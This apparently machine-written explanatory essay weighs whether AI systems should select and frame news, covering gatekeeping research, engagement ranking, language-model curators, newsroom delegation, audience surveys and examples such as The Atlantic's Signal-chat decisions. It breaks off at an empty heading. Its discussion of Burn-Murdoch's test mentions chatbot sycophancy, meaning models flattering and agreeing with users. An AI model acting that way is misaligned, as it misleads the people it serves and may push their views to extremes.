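# Whether AI systems should be trusted to curate news and decide what the public is told

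## What editors decide and how much of it AI systems already do

News curation is choosing, ordering and framing news items for an audience, including deciding what to leave out. For most of the history of newspapers and broadcasting, human editors did this work. Software now does a good deal of it. It sorts the posts in social media feeds, writes summaries at the top of search results and answers questions about current events. At a few small outlets, it also picks, writes and publishes the stories. People disagree about whether AI systems should hold the editor's power, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing the several jobs an editor does.

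### One story, from the council chamber to the reader

Suppose a city council votes 6–3 to close a public swimming pool, and the vote is the fourteenth item on a long agenda.

Suppose a city council votes 6–3 to close its last public pool. First, somebody has to find the story by sitting through the meeting or reading the minutes. Everything an outlet finds on a given day makes up its candidate pool, and no later step can add a story that was missed. Then somebody verifies the details, such as whether the count was really 6–3 and whether the vote is final or needs a second reading. An editor with two hundred candidates and room for twenty decides whether to select this one and how to rank it, from the top of the front page to the bottom of page nine. Somebody also frames it. "Council shuts last public pool" and "Council saves $400,000 a year" can both be accurate, but they give readers different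 impressions of the vote.

Editors drop some stories to make room for others, and reporters leave facts out of the stories that run, such as that one of the six owns the land next door. Finally, if the clerk calls to say that the count was 5–4, the outlet has to publish a correction, preferably where readers of the first version will see it. Hardly anyone can catch a vote that nobody reported, so omissions are harder to detect than a wrong count, which a reader who attended the meeting could notice.

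Editors already use software for several of these steps. At the Plain Dealer, Cleveland's largest newspaper, the editor Chris Quinn has brought in AI tools that transcribe local government meetings and search municipal websites for leads, according to The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*. Such a tool could well be the first to flag the pool.

### Gatekeeping

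Scholars of journalism call the whole process gatekeeping, because somebody decides which few of the many available items reach the public. The term comes from the social psychologist Kurt Lewin, who during the Second World War studied how to change what American families ate. In work published in 1943, he observed that food reaches the table through channels, from shop or garden to kitchen to plate, and that at each point somebody decides whether it goes further. That person was usually the housewife, so a campaign aimed at anyone else in the family would largely fail.

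David Manning White, a journalism professor at Boston University, applied the idea in a newsroom in 1950. He studied a wire editor at a morning paper with a circulation of 30,000 in the American Midwest, whose job was to choose among the dispatches sent in by news agencies. For one week the editor, whom White called "Mr. Gates", kept every dispatch he rejected and wrote down why. He rejected about nine-tenths of the dispatches he received. Many of his reasons were mundane, such as that the page was full or he had already used another report of the same event. Copy that arrived late in the shift was less likely to be used, whatever its merits. Other reasons were personal ("too Red", "don't care for suicides"). White concluded that news selection is highly subjective and rests on the gatekeeper's own experiences, attitudes and expectations.

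That was one man in one week, and later work suggests otherwise. In 2001 Pamela Shoemaker and three colleagues looked at newspaper coverage of bills in the US Congress. They asked editors how newsworthy each bill was and journalists about their education, politics, voting and work experience. Newsworthiness predicted how much coverage a bill got, while the journalists' personal traits did not have a significant effect. This suggests that a shared professional standard influences coverage more than individual quirks do. It doesn't show that the standard is neutral, since editors supplied the newsworthiness ratings. An AI system that learns from what editors have published could pick up the quirks, the shared standard, or some blend of the two.

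News still passes through a gate online, because readers have limited time even though websites have unlimited space. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, estimates in *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) that UK adults spend 72 minutes a day on news. Whatever decides the order of items therefore now does much of what Mr. Gates did when he threw stories away.

### Three kinds of machine curator

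AI systems that make editorial decisions work in very different ways, so an argument that is right about one kind may be wrong about another.

Engagement ranking is the oldest of them and the most widespread. The system gathers a few hundred or a few thousand items that it could show a particular user. For each item it estimates, from the past behaviour of this user and of similar users, the probability that the user will click, watch, share or reply. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, adds up the results and sorts the items by the total:

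$\text{score} = w_1 P(\text{click}) + w_2 P(\text{share}) + w_3 P(\text{reply}) + \dots$

Suppose a click has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 10 (these numbers are made up, and replies are ignored). If the pool closure has a 3% chance of a click and a 0.2% chance of a share, it scores 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. A video of stray dogs with an 8% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.18 and goes first. The sum has no term for importance or truth, so they affect the order only by affecting what people click on, unless the company adds a term or a filter for them, as companies do. Google Discover, the feed that many phones show beside the search box, is a familiar personalised feed. It suggests news, older articles and videos based on a user's interests and search history, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026).

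A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions. To use one as a curator, the operator gives it a set of stories and an instruction, such as "rank these twenty stories by how much they matter to a resident of this city", and the model returns them in order. Because the model processes the text of each story, the instruction can refer directly to importance, balance or local relevance, which the engagement formula cannot do. Anything else in the text, such as an outlet's name, can also affect the ranking. The model can rank only the stories it receives, so a person or another system has already chosen the candidates.

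*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) tested the simplest version of this task. It took 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that sets articles from left, centre and right side by side, and had models choose among the articles on each event. On a much larger scale, the social network X began ranking its feeds with the Grok model in late 2025.

Chatbots that search and summarise do more of the editor's job at once. When a user asks what the council decided, the system turns the question into one or more searches, fetches pages, and gives passages from them, along with the question, to a language model, which writes an answer, often with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The material can also come from a news organisation's own archive. Digiday's *Inside Reuters’ agentic AI video experiment* reports that the news agency Reuters has been building a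 searchable archive of its own reporting for models to base their answers on, because its newsroom AI editor, Rob Lang, thinks models struggle to separate bad web content from reliable information.

A chatbot finds, selects, frames and omits material between the question and the reply. The user sees a finished paragraph and perhaps four links, but not the thirty pages that the search passed over. Some products, such as ChatGPT Pulse and Huxe, compile personal news briefings without being asked a question, using stored information such as calendars, emails and interests, according to CJR's *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?* Google is more cautious with certain news queries, particularly those about breaking news. For these, it switches off AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, and shows a row of publishers' stories instead, according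 to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

### How much of the decision gets handed over

Delegation means giving some or all of an editorial decision to an AI system, whether or not a person can still overrule it.

At the bottom of the scale, the software suggests and a person decides. The Plain Dealer's headline tool belongs here, since reporters can ignore its suggestions. One level up, the software drafts the story and a person reviews it before publication. The Plain Dealer does this too, under the byline "Advance Local Express Desk", so it makes more sense to assign a level to each step than to a whole outlet. Larger organisations mostly stay near these two levels. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*, compared the published policies of Reuters, the BBC and the Guardian. Reuters journalists verify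 AI-generated content before publication and the BBC requires human review, while the Guardian keeps AI to support work such as transcription.

At a higher level, the software also decides what is worth covering. Tobitt's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out 'first-line' news reporting* describes how Mediahuis, a Belgian group with about 25 titles, is experimenting with a chain of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) for routine news. A commissioning agent takes in material from parliaments, news agencies, companies and politicians' accounts, and picks what would be relevant to a title's audience and has "public value". Other agents write the story, find pictures, and check for legal problems and factual errors. A person then reviews the result and publishes it. That person can stop a bad story, but won't see what the commissioning agent passed over,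 such as a council vote, unless somebody goes back through the source material.

The top two levels are found in AI-native newsrooms, outlets built from the start around such agents. Gretel Kahn interviewed five of their founders and operators for the Reuters Institute, and other outlets have relayed her account. Nicholas De Leon's Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, uses AI to produce records of council meetings automatically, while De Leon edits all high-stakes pieces himself, according to 72news.ru's *В МВД призвали маркировать созданный нейросетями контент* (2026). The other pieces presumably get a lighter check or none. At the Italian site Redazione Zero, the agents select, write, check and publish with no human review beforehand, according to Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل غرف التحرير* (2026).

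Social media feeds reached the top of this scale for ranking long ago. They handle too many posts for anyone to review individual choices. When Elon Musk announced X's move to Grok, he spoke of more than 100 million posts a day, according to *Polarization by Default* (2026).

An outlet's official level can also mislead. In the trade, a "human in the loop" is a person who reviews or can stop a machine's decision before it takes effect. The business site Quartz promises human editorial oversight of its AI-assisted work. But Press Gazette's *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* counted at least 52 articles under a single reporter's name on 8 October 2026. Over an eight-hour day, that is about nine minutes an article for everything from choosing the subject to reading the final text. Quartz is officially at the second level, but in practice it may be close to the top.

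### Editorial authority

Handing over editorial work is different from handing over editorial authority. Editorial authority here means the right to decide what is published, the knowledge that justifies the decision, and the duty to answer for it. In an ordinary newsroom, one person has all three. The editor who puts the pool closure on the front page has the right to do so, knows the city well enough to defend the choice, and answers the complaints if the count was wrong.

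An editor's responsibility for what is published can carry the risk of jail, which an AI model cannot face. At a panel covered in the Reuters Institute's *International Journalism Festival 2026* (2026), Olle Zachrison, who leads the News AI team at BBC News, asked how newsrooms should handle interactive AI products when editors in some countries can go to jail for anything they publish.

Delegation separates the right to decide, the knowledge, and the duty to answer for the result. At Redazione Zero, the agents have the right to decide each morning. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets their rules, accepts responsibility for the results, and makes every decision about correcting or withdrawing a story himself. He therefore answers for articles he had not read when they appeared. Whether the agents have the knowledge is an empirical question, and much of the argument about machine editors depends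 on the answer. On a large platform, it is harder to say who holds the duty, since the engineer who decided how heavily to weight shares did not choose any particular story.

### How many people get their news this way

How much of an editor's work AI systems already do depends heavily on which kind of curator one counts. The broadest survey is the Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, which in 2026 covered 48 markets and about 97,500 people. Of those surveyed, 10% said they used AI chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called them their main source. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Among users, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news, and 33% ask the chatbot to assess whether a news source is reliable, which hands over some of the verifying too.

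A newer survey, for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), found similar numbers. YouGov questioned 18,921 people in nine countries between mid-August and late September. Of these, 8% had used generative AI for news in the past week (12% in the United States), according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). In the six countries with earlier data, the share rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 9% in 2026, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) by Simon, who co-wrote the report.

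Ofcom found that 21% of UK adults had used an AI app or service for news, while the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report puts the UK at 4%, the lowest of all its markets. Ofcom asked about AI tools in general over the past month, and the Reuters Institute asked about standalone chatbots over the past week, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show a fivefold rise.

These figures count only people who chose to use an AI tool. Far more people come across one without seeking it out. Simon reports that 57% of people in the nine-country survey had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine in the past week, though not necessarily about news. In the Digital News Report, 54% of people get news from social media and video networks, which for the first time is more than get it from television (52%) or from news organisations' own sites and apps (51%). Most of that 54%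 will have seen at least some of their news in an order that software chose. Surveys can't easily measure how much of that software is now a language model, because people scrolling through a feed can't see what sorted it.

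## The case that machines could select news more even-handedly than editors

Supporters of machine selection argue that human editors have measurable biases, which come from their politics, their class, their habits and their outlet's owners. A language model, they say, can apply one written instruction to every item and take in far more sources than any newsroom. They add that people can find and reduce a model's unfairness by running it repeatedly over the same material, changing one detail at a time.

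Even-handedness means judging opposing views by the same standard. If an even-handed editor runs a residents' group's complaint about a pool closure, they will also run an equally well-supported statement from the councillors who voted for it. People define that standard in several conflicting ways, and the case for machines depends on at least one of those definitions being workable.

### How editors lean

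The most useful studies are those in which researchers know what editors turned down. Election campaigns make this possible because parties publish their press releases, which researchers can compare with the coverage. *Partisan Bias in Message Selection* (Haselmayer, Wagner and Meyer, 2017) compared 1,496 party press releases from Austria's 2013 parliamentary campaign with 6,512 media reports. Newsworthiness affected which messages got coverage, but outlets were also more likely to report messages from the parties their readers favoured.

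Haselmayer and colleagues found that this bias was larger for messages with high news value. One might expect the reverse, since every outlet has to cover big news and editors have more choice over minor items. The bias also follows the politics of the readers, which the editor may or may not share. A newspaper that picks what its readers like to see is doing something close to engagement ranking by hand.

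In *Whose News?*, Jacobs, Matthews and colleagues (2021) compared the tone of economic reporting in 32 high-circulation US newspapers over about 40 years with changes in the incomes of different groups. The tone closely tracked the incomes of the richest households and barely responded to changes in other people's incomes. This can happen without any editor favouring the rich, because newspapers report on totals, such as overall growth. When most of the growth goes to the affluent, positive coverage of the total mostly reflects their gains.

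Habit also influences which stories editors choose. Meyer, Haselmayer and Wagner (2020), in *Who Gets into the Papers?*, examined 1,613 party press releases and found that messages were more likely to be covered if they addressed issues already important to the media or to other parties. A party that raises a neglected problem is therefore less likely to get coverage than one that joins an existing debate.

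Data for Progress' *There's No Liberal Bias in What the Media Chooses to Cover*, however, examined Donald Trump's complaints that the press ignored his successes and reported no liberal bias in which potential stories journalists choose to pursue. That fits what Shoemaker and her colleagues found about journalists' personal traits. So the premise that editors select news unevenly holds, but more narrowly than many people who repeat it assume. Editors favour their readers' parties, the economic fortunes of the well-off and issues that are already in the news. The popular charge that left-wing journalists bury right-wing stories has much weaker support.

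AI models have owners too. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Chris Roper complains that the public has exchanged media owners for the owners of AI companies, who he thinks are even less inclined to challenge the powerful.

### One rule, tested many times

Most of an editor's rules are unwritten, but the operator of a language-model curator has to write at least some rules down, and anyone who can see them can object to them. The same model then handles every item. Unlike Mr. Gates, it can process the last dispatch of the night as thoroughly as the first, and it can also process the minutes of every council in the state.

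Language models also behave much the same way for everyone until a user gives them instructions or context, as Dylan Matthews points out in *Pro-social media*. His example is the death of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in her car in Minneapolis. On X, people asked Grok whether the images showed her trying to run the agent over, and Grok answered that they did not. Many conservatives in the thread disliked that answer, but Matthews writes that Claude, GPT and Gemini give similar ones. A social media feed would more likely have shown each side its own version of events.

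The strongest argument is that a model can be tested repeatedly. Suppose four parties each put out 50 press releases, so that each has 25% of a pool of 200. A model selects 20, nine of them from Party A. That is 45% of the selection, so the directional bias (a group's share of the selected items minus its share of the pool) is +20 percentage points. The result might be fair if Party A's releases contained more news. A tester can check by swapping the party names, leaving the rest of each text unchanged, and running the selection again. If the extra places go to the releases that now carry Party A's name, the model is responding to the name rather than the content. The operator can then remove the names or rewrite the instruction, and repeat the test the next morning.

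Nobody can do this with an editor, because the editor would remember the first round and notice the second. Researchers can still audit editors by examining what they publish, as Haselmayer and colleagues did, but their study appeared four years after the campaign it covered.

Still, the ability to test a model does not ensure that anyone has tested and corrected it. Outsiders need access, the operator has to act on the results, and the company may replace the model a month later. Researchers have begun auditing how models select news, and their results should count for more than the possibility of an audit. A written rule such as "Rank these stories by how much they matter to a resident" also settles less than it seems to, because the meaning of "matter" depends on what the model learned in training. If that meaning is slanted, the model will apply the slant consistently to every story and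 every reader.

### Knowhere News

A startup called Knowhere News, which launched in 2018 with $1.8 million in seed funding, tried to build much of this. Futurism reported at the time that its software picked a topic popular online and gathered details from more than a thousand sources, both left-leaning and right-leaning. The software then wrote an "impartial" account, sometimes within 60 seconds. For some political stories, it also wrote "Left" and "Right" versions. When the US government decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, the impartial headline announced the decision. The left version led with California's lawsuit against the administration, and the right version with liberals' objections.

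All three headlines could be accurate. They differ in which fact comes first, so even the impartial version involved an editorial choice.

People made many of the other choices. Knowhere's founders decided in advance how trustworthy each source was. Two editors reviewed every story, and the software learned from their changes. Nathaniel Barling, the co-founder and editor-in-chief, approved each story before publication. Futurism worried that the editors would pass their own biases on to the system, but the choice of topics looks like a bigger problem. Knowhere chose stories by popularity, so it would never have covered a council vote that nobody was sharing, however impartially its software wrote.

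### Compared with a feed

The case for letting a language model select news is easier to make when the alternative is a social media feed rather than a careful editor. For the many people who get their news from a feed, the comparison with the feed matters more.

The economics writer Noah Smith, in an essay republished by Asia Times, collects evidence against social media feeds. In a preregistered audit, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a plain newest-first order. The engagement ranking gave more prominence to emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents. Watson and colleagues studied 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites and about 579 million social media posts, and found that users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles.

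At that rate, an engagement formula would give a negative report on the pool closure nearly twice as many points for sharing as a neutral one, although both describe the same vote.

A language model with a sensible instruction could do better than that. But a company can also tell one to pick whatever will keep a user scrolling, and X already uses a language model to rank its feeds. Whether readers are better off also depends on what they give up. Evidence about Twitter is of very little use for judging what happens when a subscriber drops a well-run local paper for a chatbot.

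### Williams on expert opinion

The philosopher Dan Williams built a broader theory on this comparison in his essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" (3 March 2026). He thinks social media moved influence from experts and established gatekeepers to ordinary people, including many who spread conspiracy theories, and that language models move some of it back towards expert opinion. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) credits the essay with the word "technocratising".

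Williams argues that AI companies compete to sell something like expert-level intelligence, so partisan or false answers make their product worse and expose them to lawsuits and embarrassment, according to Roper. A model can also address one person's particular doubts about vaccines politely and for as long as that person likes, and Williams thinks people resist human experts partly because experts can be condescending, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* adds that newspapers and academic publishers supply a much larger share of the training text than of the internet as a whole, and that companies then train the models further to follow mainstream expert views.

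Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says his main evidence is his own heavy use of language models, as Hvylya notes in a separate article. He expects only a marginal effect, and thinks an immigration policy closer to what voters want would do far more to reduce right-wing populism. He also accepts that experts are sometimes wrong, and that a narrower range of opinion could be dangerous.

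His point about incentives is open to dispute. Brady and Finkel (2026), two professors at Northwestern University, think AI companies have an incentive to build models that flatter users. They expect that flattery, combined with the models' persuasive power, would affect the public as social media already does, but more strongly. Companies probably face pressure toward both accuracy and flattery. A law firm that pays for a model wants correct answers, while somebody who chats with one every evening may prefer agreement. Testing how the models behave would show which pressure is stronger.

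### Burn-Murdoch's test

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, tried to measure this in a column of 28 March 2026. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. Each chatbot discussed each topic several times with simulated users, which were themselves language models playing members of the public. Half of these had no background information, according to Hvylya, and the others had beliefs drawn from the survey data. He then estimated each user's new opinion by averaging the opening position with the chatbot's reply, at 80% to 20%:

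$\text{new opinion} = 0.8 \times \text{opening opinion} + 0.2 \times \text{chatbot's reply}$

As an invented example, suppose opinions run from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right) and the chatbot's reply sits at 40. A user who starts at 95 ends at 84, and one who starts at 5 ends at 12. The gap between them shrinks from 90 points to 72.

Burn-Murdoch found that Grok moved users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them about as far towards the centre-left. On average, hardliners on both sides ended up less extreme.

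James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist in Toronto, attacked the method a week later in UnHerd (2026), starting with the 20% figure. Burn-Murdoch had justified it with a study in the journal Science, in which people talked with models specifically instructed to persuade them. Rosen-Birch says the study compared persuasion strategies and gives no reason to think that every user moves a fifth of the way towards a chatbot's ordinary opinions.

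He seems right about that, and the formula shows how much the objection matters. With any weight above zero, users move towards the chatbot's reply. A weight of 10% would halve the movement without changing its direction. But averaging also guarantees that opinions converge whenever the chatbot gives everyone much the same reply, whatever that reply is. So Burn-Murdoch measured where the chatbots' replies fall, but assumed that people move towards them. Real hardliners may give a chatbot's view no weight, and so not move.

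Rosen-Birch also objects to the simulated people, arguing that we learn little about a voter when one language model agrees with another, especially as models tend to agree. By his own description, though, the calculation uses only the simulated user's opening opinion and the chatbot's reply, so it doesn't depend on anyone, real or simulated, changing their mind. The objection is stronger against the conversations themselves, since real people may raise these subjects quite differently.

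His remaining complaint is about sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with and flatter their users. In the formula, a chatbot that mirrors a user at 95 leaves that user at 95, and one that goes further makes the user more extreme. Burn-Murdoch's column had already reported that hardliners on both sides still moved towards the centre on average, even when the chatbots knew their politics. That is a fair answer for the conversations he simulated, but it is less reassuring about someone who has talked to the same chatbot for months. Matthews, who is broadly on Burn-Murdoch's side, says sycophancy concerns him most. He suspects that the worst cases involve a minority of users who have given a model a great deal of context, but he isn't sure.

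The test also concerned the chatbots' conversations about political topics, not their selection of news stories, so the results are only indirect evidence of how they would curate news.

### Expert views and even-handedness

Moving readers towards expert opinion is different from being even-handed, though people who are hopeful about AI often confuse the two. The invented chatbot at 40 pulls in both extremes, but it also moves a moderate conservative from 60 to 56 and leaves a moderate left-winger at 40. Burn-Murdoch's results follow this pattern, since three of his four chatbots moved most users slightly to the left. A plainer case comes from Denmark, where researchers found that chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

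Even the optimists disagree about what models will converge on. Williams expects them to follow experts, while Smith expects them to end up closer to the average of the country, because the training text comes from both Democrats and Republicans. A model can't do both on issues where most voters and most specialists disagree, as they often do about rent control. The Argument, which describes the training text as left-leaning, expects a third outcome and warns that a shared picture of reality isn't necessarily true.

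On factual questions, a system can follow the evidence even-handedly and still produce lopsided results. Renault and colleagues, cited in Smith's Asia Times essay, studied about 1.67 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X and found that Grok was more likely to correct posts by Republicans than by Democrats. Republicans may have posted more false claims during those months, or Grok may have applied a stricter standard to them. The correction rates alone don't show which explanation is right. Testing that would require giving the model equally false claims from both sides.

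Expert knowledge helps less in deciding what belongs on the front page. An economist can estimate what the pool costs the city, but has no special knowledge of whether readers should hear first about the $400,000 or about the children who will miss swimming lessons. Experts' preferred measures can also introduce bias. The newspapers that Jacobs and colleagues studied ended up tracking the fortunes of the rich by reporting overall growth, a respectable economic statistic. A model that learned from economists which numbers matter could easily do the same.

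American television news in the 1960s united its audience around respectable opinion without being fair to everyone. On a typical evening, about 90% of viewers were watching one of three network newscasts, all of which relied heavily on politicians, military officials and credentialed experts, according to Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026). In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, Matthews notes, a correspondent could say the same things on air without trouble. A machine curator that followed the respectable opinion of 1961 would probably have cut Smith's commentary too.

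## The case for leaving editorial decisions to people

Someone can accept that editors favour stories already in the news and the parties their readers support, and still want people to make the decisions, because the main arguments for this view don't require editors to be fair. They concern what an editor can find out, what it means to rank one story above another, and who answers for the result. A leak to The Atlantic in 2025 illustrates all three, and the magazine's editors were unusually open about their reasons.

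### The Signal chat

In March 2025, senior US officials discussed air strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, in a Signal group chat. According to Common Dreams, Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, had apparently added Jeffrey Goldberg, The Atlantic's editor-in-chief, by mistake. Goldberg saw the timetable of an attack before it began, and later had to decide how much of it to print.

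His first story ran on Monday 24 March, nine days after the strikes. It described the chat but left out details of weapons and timing. The magazine's general rule, quoted in Political Wire's *Here Are the Attack Plans Trump’s Advisers Shared* (2025), is not to publish information about military operations if that information could endanger the lives of US personnel.

Officials then said the chat contained nothing sensitive and accused the magazine of lying. Goldberg told Bennett and Warsi of PBS News Hour that the magazine spent Tuesday asking the CIA, the National Security Council and other agencies whether publishing the texts could harm Americans in the field. Most did not reply. The White House said it would prefer that he not publish, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). On Wednesday the magazine published the texts, including the times of the strikes. It withheld only the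 name of the CIA director's chief of staff, which the agency had asked it to leave out, according to Axios' *The Atlantic publishes more Signal messages after Trump admin denials* (2025).

### Context

Stenbom Swedling, who founded a research lab at the Nordic media group Schibsted, argues in *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?* that journalists have to judge what is worth noticing and what is relevant "in context and not just in data". She thinks such judgements aren't computational problems, even if a machine can approximate them statistically.

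Advocates of human editors argue that whether a story should run depends partly on facts outside its text, such as local history, timing and who might get hurt. Some of these facts aren't written down, so an editor has to know whom to ask. An AI system works from existing text, so these advocates conclude that it will misjudge the stories in which unwritten facts matter most.

Goldberg had the same messages on Monday and Wednesday but made different decisions about them. In between, officials had publicly denied that the texts were sensitive, and any system with web search could have found those denials. But the CIA made its request only because someone had asked. Goldberg told ABC that the magazine had asked whether anything in the texts could endanger someone "without us even understanding why", according to Good Morning America's *'Nonsense': Atlantic editor-in-chief blasts Trump administration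 'smokescreens' on Signal chat*. He knew that he might not recognise a dangerous detail, and he knew who could identify one for him.

Some stories depend on unwritten facts, and better models won't change that. But the claim that AI systems work only from existing text describes present products, and it is becoming less true. An AI agent can already email a press office, though the CIA might not tell it anything, since most agencies didn't answer even Goldberg. Officials confide in editors they know and whose promises they have some reason to trust. An AI agent might earn the same trust one day, but that would depend on the officials as much as on the model. For now, models also seem better at filtering out obvious noise than at fine judgements such as whether a lead is new, as a reporter found in a trial described in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025).

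A stronger version of the objection is that news judgement may be a skill people cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, writing that "we can know more than we can tell." Goldberg made a claim of this kind in an interview, after confirming that the chat named an undercover CIA officer. He said he had been doing this for more than 30 years and "I know what sensitive technical information looks like", according to Mediaite. The sociologist Harry Collins adds that groups share some tacit knowledge, in the form of norms that change too often for anyone to write down. If news judgement is tacit in this way, written instructions cannot pass it on to a model.

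Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of such judgement people can put into words. Their data on journalism include which press releases 17 outlets picked up and which articles news sites placed on their homepages. They first predicted these choices using simple computer checks and written criteria that a language model applied to each text. They then trained a second model on the texts and the choices, so it could also use patterns nobody had named.

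They scored each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly picked chosen item above a randomly picked rejected one. Guessing scores 0.5, so the share of the predictable judgement that words can capture is:

$\text{share} = \dfrac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{trained}} - 0.5}$

If the written criteria scored 0.76 and the trained model 0.80, to use invented numbers, subtracting 0.50 from each would give a share of 0.26 / 0.30, or about 87%. Spangher and colleagues put the real share at 85% or more for journalism and lower for fiction and academic peer review. In one case, the trained model gave a high rating to a BBC feature on aphantasia, the inability to form mental images, but the written criteria did not.

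This is evidence against the idea that news judgement can't be described. Even the remainder isn't clearly something only people can do, because a machine learned it from examples. But the percentage covers only choices that someone could predict from the text. When an editor cuts a name because the CIA called back, the reason isn't in the text, so neither predictor could find it. The study therefore weakens the argument from tacit skill much more than the argument about asking people.

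The best reply to the context objection is that editors often don't ask anyone either. Mr. Gates, White's wire editor, turned down many dispatches simply for lack of space. Long experience also doesn't guarantee that people will judge consistently or agree with one another. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors, who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

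The context objection is a good argument for keeping an editor who calls people to learn more about a story. It is a much weaker argument for keeping one who ranks routine stories after reading only their first paragraphs, because that editor is working from the same text a model would have.

### Worldviews

Even if an AI system could ask the CIA about the risk to an intelligence officer and got a frank answer, somebody would still have to decide how much risk the public's knowledge is worth. The Society of Professional Journalists tells American journalists in its code of ethics both to seek and report the truth and to minimise harm, but it doesn't specify how much harm a given amount of truth justifies.

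The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that this kind of gap is permanent. He thought some values conflict and have no common measure, so choosing between them always means giving up something important. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this view to AI. If Berlin is right, more data won't reveal the correct weights for these values, because none exist.

Here are three things that The Atlantic could have done on the Wednesday, with invented scores out of 10:

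| Option | What the public learns | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing more | 2 | 10 |
| Publish the texts without the name | 8 | 8 |
| Publish the texts with the name | 8 | 4 |

Printing the name is worse for safety and, on these scores, adds nothing of value to what the public knows, so an editor can rule it out without weighing one value against the other. Staying silent is safer than publishing without the name, but it leaves the public less informed. If safety counts *w* times as much as public knowledge, staying silent scores 2 + 10*w* and publishing without the name scores 8 + 8*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 3. The magazine should publish without the name if *w* is lower and stay silent if it is higher, but the table doesn't establish what *w* should be.

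According to *The Specification Trap*, a system at this point can use a built-in weighting, break the tie arbitrarily or leave the decision to a person. A system that averages its sources uses a built-in weighting without disclosing it. Suppose twelve of its twenty sources lead with the officials' denials and eight with the attack times. Its summary leads with the denials, although nobody has decided that they matter more. The engineer who picked the sources determined which came first, probably without thinking of it as an editorial decision.

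The argument rests on three claims: that choosing a lead story means ranking values, that no common measure determines the ranking, and that an averaging system produces a ranking no one has made or defended. Philosophers dispute the second claim, which holds that no such measure exists even in principle. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, accepts it but notes a minority view that hard choices are hard only because people don't know enough. If that view is right, a much better model could in principle find the correct ranking.

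Machines' tendency to hide their choices seems to be a fault of present designs. Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, starts with a test for a truly hard choice. Suppose an editor thinks neither publishing nor withholding a story is better, and then learns that one worrying detail is harmless. This makes publishing slightly better than it was, so if the two options had been exactly equal, publishing would now be the better one. An editor who is still torn was facing incommensurable options, meaning that neither was better and they weren't equal either.

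Wang argues that a system built to maximise a single score can't recognise such a case, because one option always scores higher or the two tie. He suggests running several scoring rules with slightly different weights and acting only when they agree. With *w* at 1, 2 and 4, the first two rules would favour publishing the Signal texts and the third would not, so the system would flag the choice as hard and could pass it to an editor. Wang hasn't tested the idea. He also thinks language models need separate treatment, because they imitate someone making a choice rather than weighing objectives of their own.

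Flagging a hard choice doesn't resolve it. Wang agrees with the philosopher Ruth Chang that people can sometimes form a preference by deliberating, even without new facts, but he doubts that AI agents have the independence to do this rather than simply pick. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends Chang's idea from one person's decisions to those that affect many people with different interests and unequal power, where weighing the options becomes political. On that reading, an editor has no better access to the right answer than a machine does, but can take a position that others can identify and argue with. Common Dreams notes that some journalists argued with Goldberg because they thought he should have published the withheld details at once.

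Editors also hide their rankings. The Atlantic's general rule protects "U.S. personnel" and doesn't mention Yemenis, although the strikes were on Yemen. The rule ranks some lives above others and gives no reason, though an American magazine may have good ones. In CJR's *When to Publish News of War* (2026), Jem Bartholomew made a similar complaint about coverage of the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. He wrote that the coverage emphasized details of the operation at the expense of attention to the people it killed, at least 40 by one Venezuelan official's count.

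A machine's operator could at least publish the weight it gives each value. A notice such as "we count safety three times as much as public knowledge" would be crude, but readers could object to it, and no newspaper prints anything like it beside its front page. Wang also warns against a double standard, since ordinary software has made choices for people for decades and nobody required it to recognise the hard ones. But he thinks the problem matters more for AI, which has a wider range of tasks and less direct supervision. The worldview objection is therefore strong against an averaging system that its owner presents as neutral, but weaker against a system whose owner openly states a point of view.

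### Responsibility

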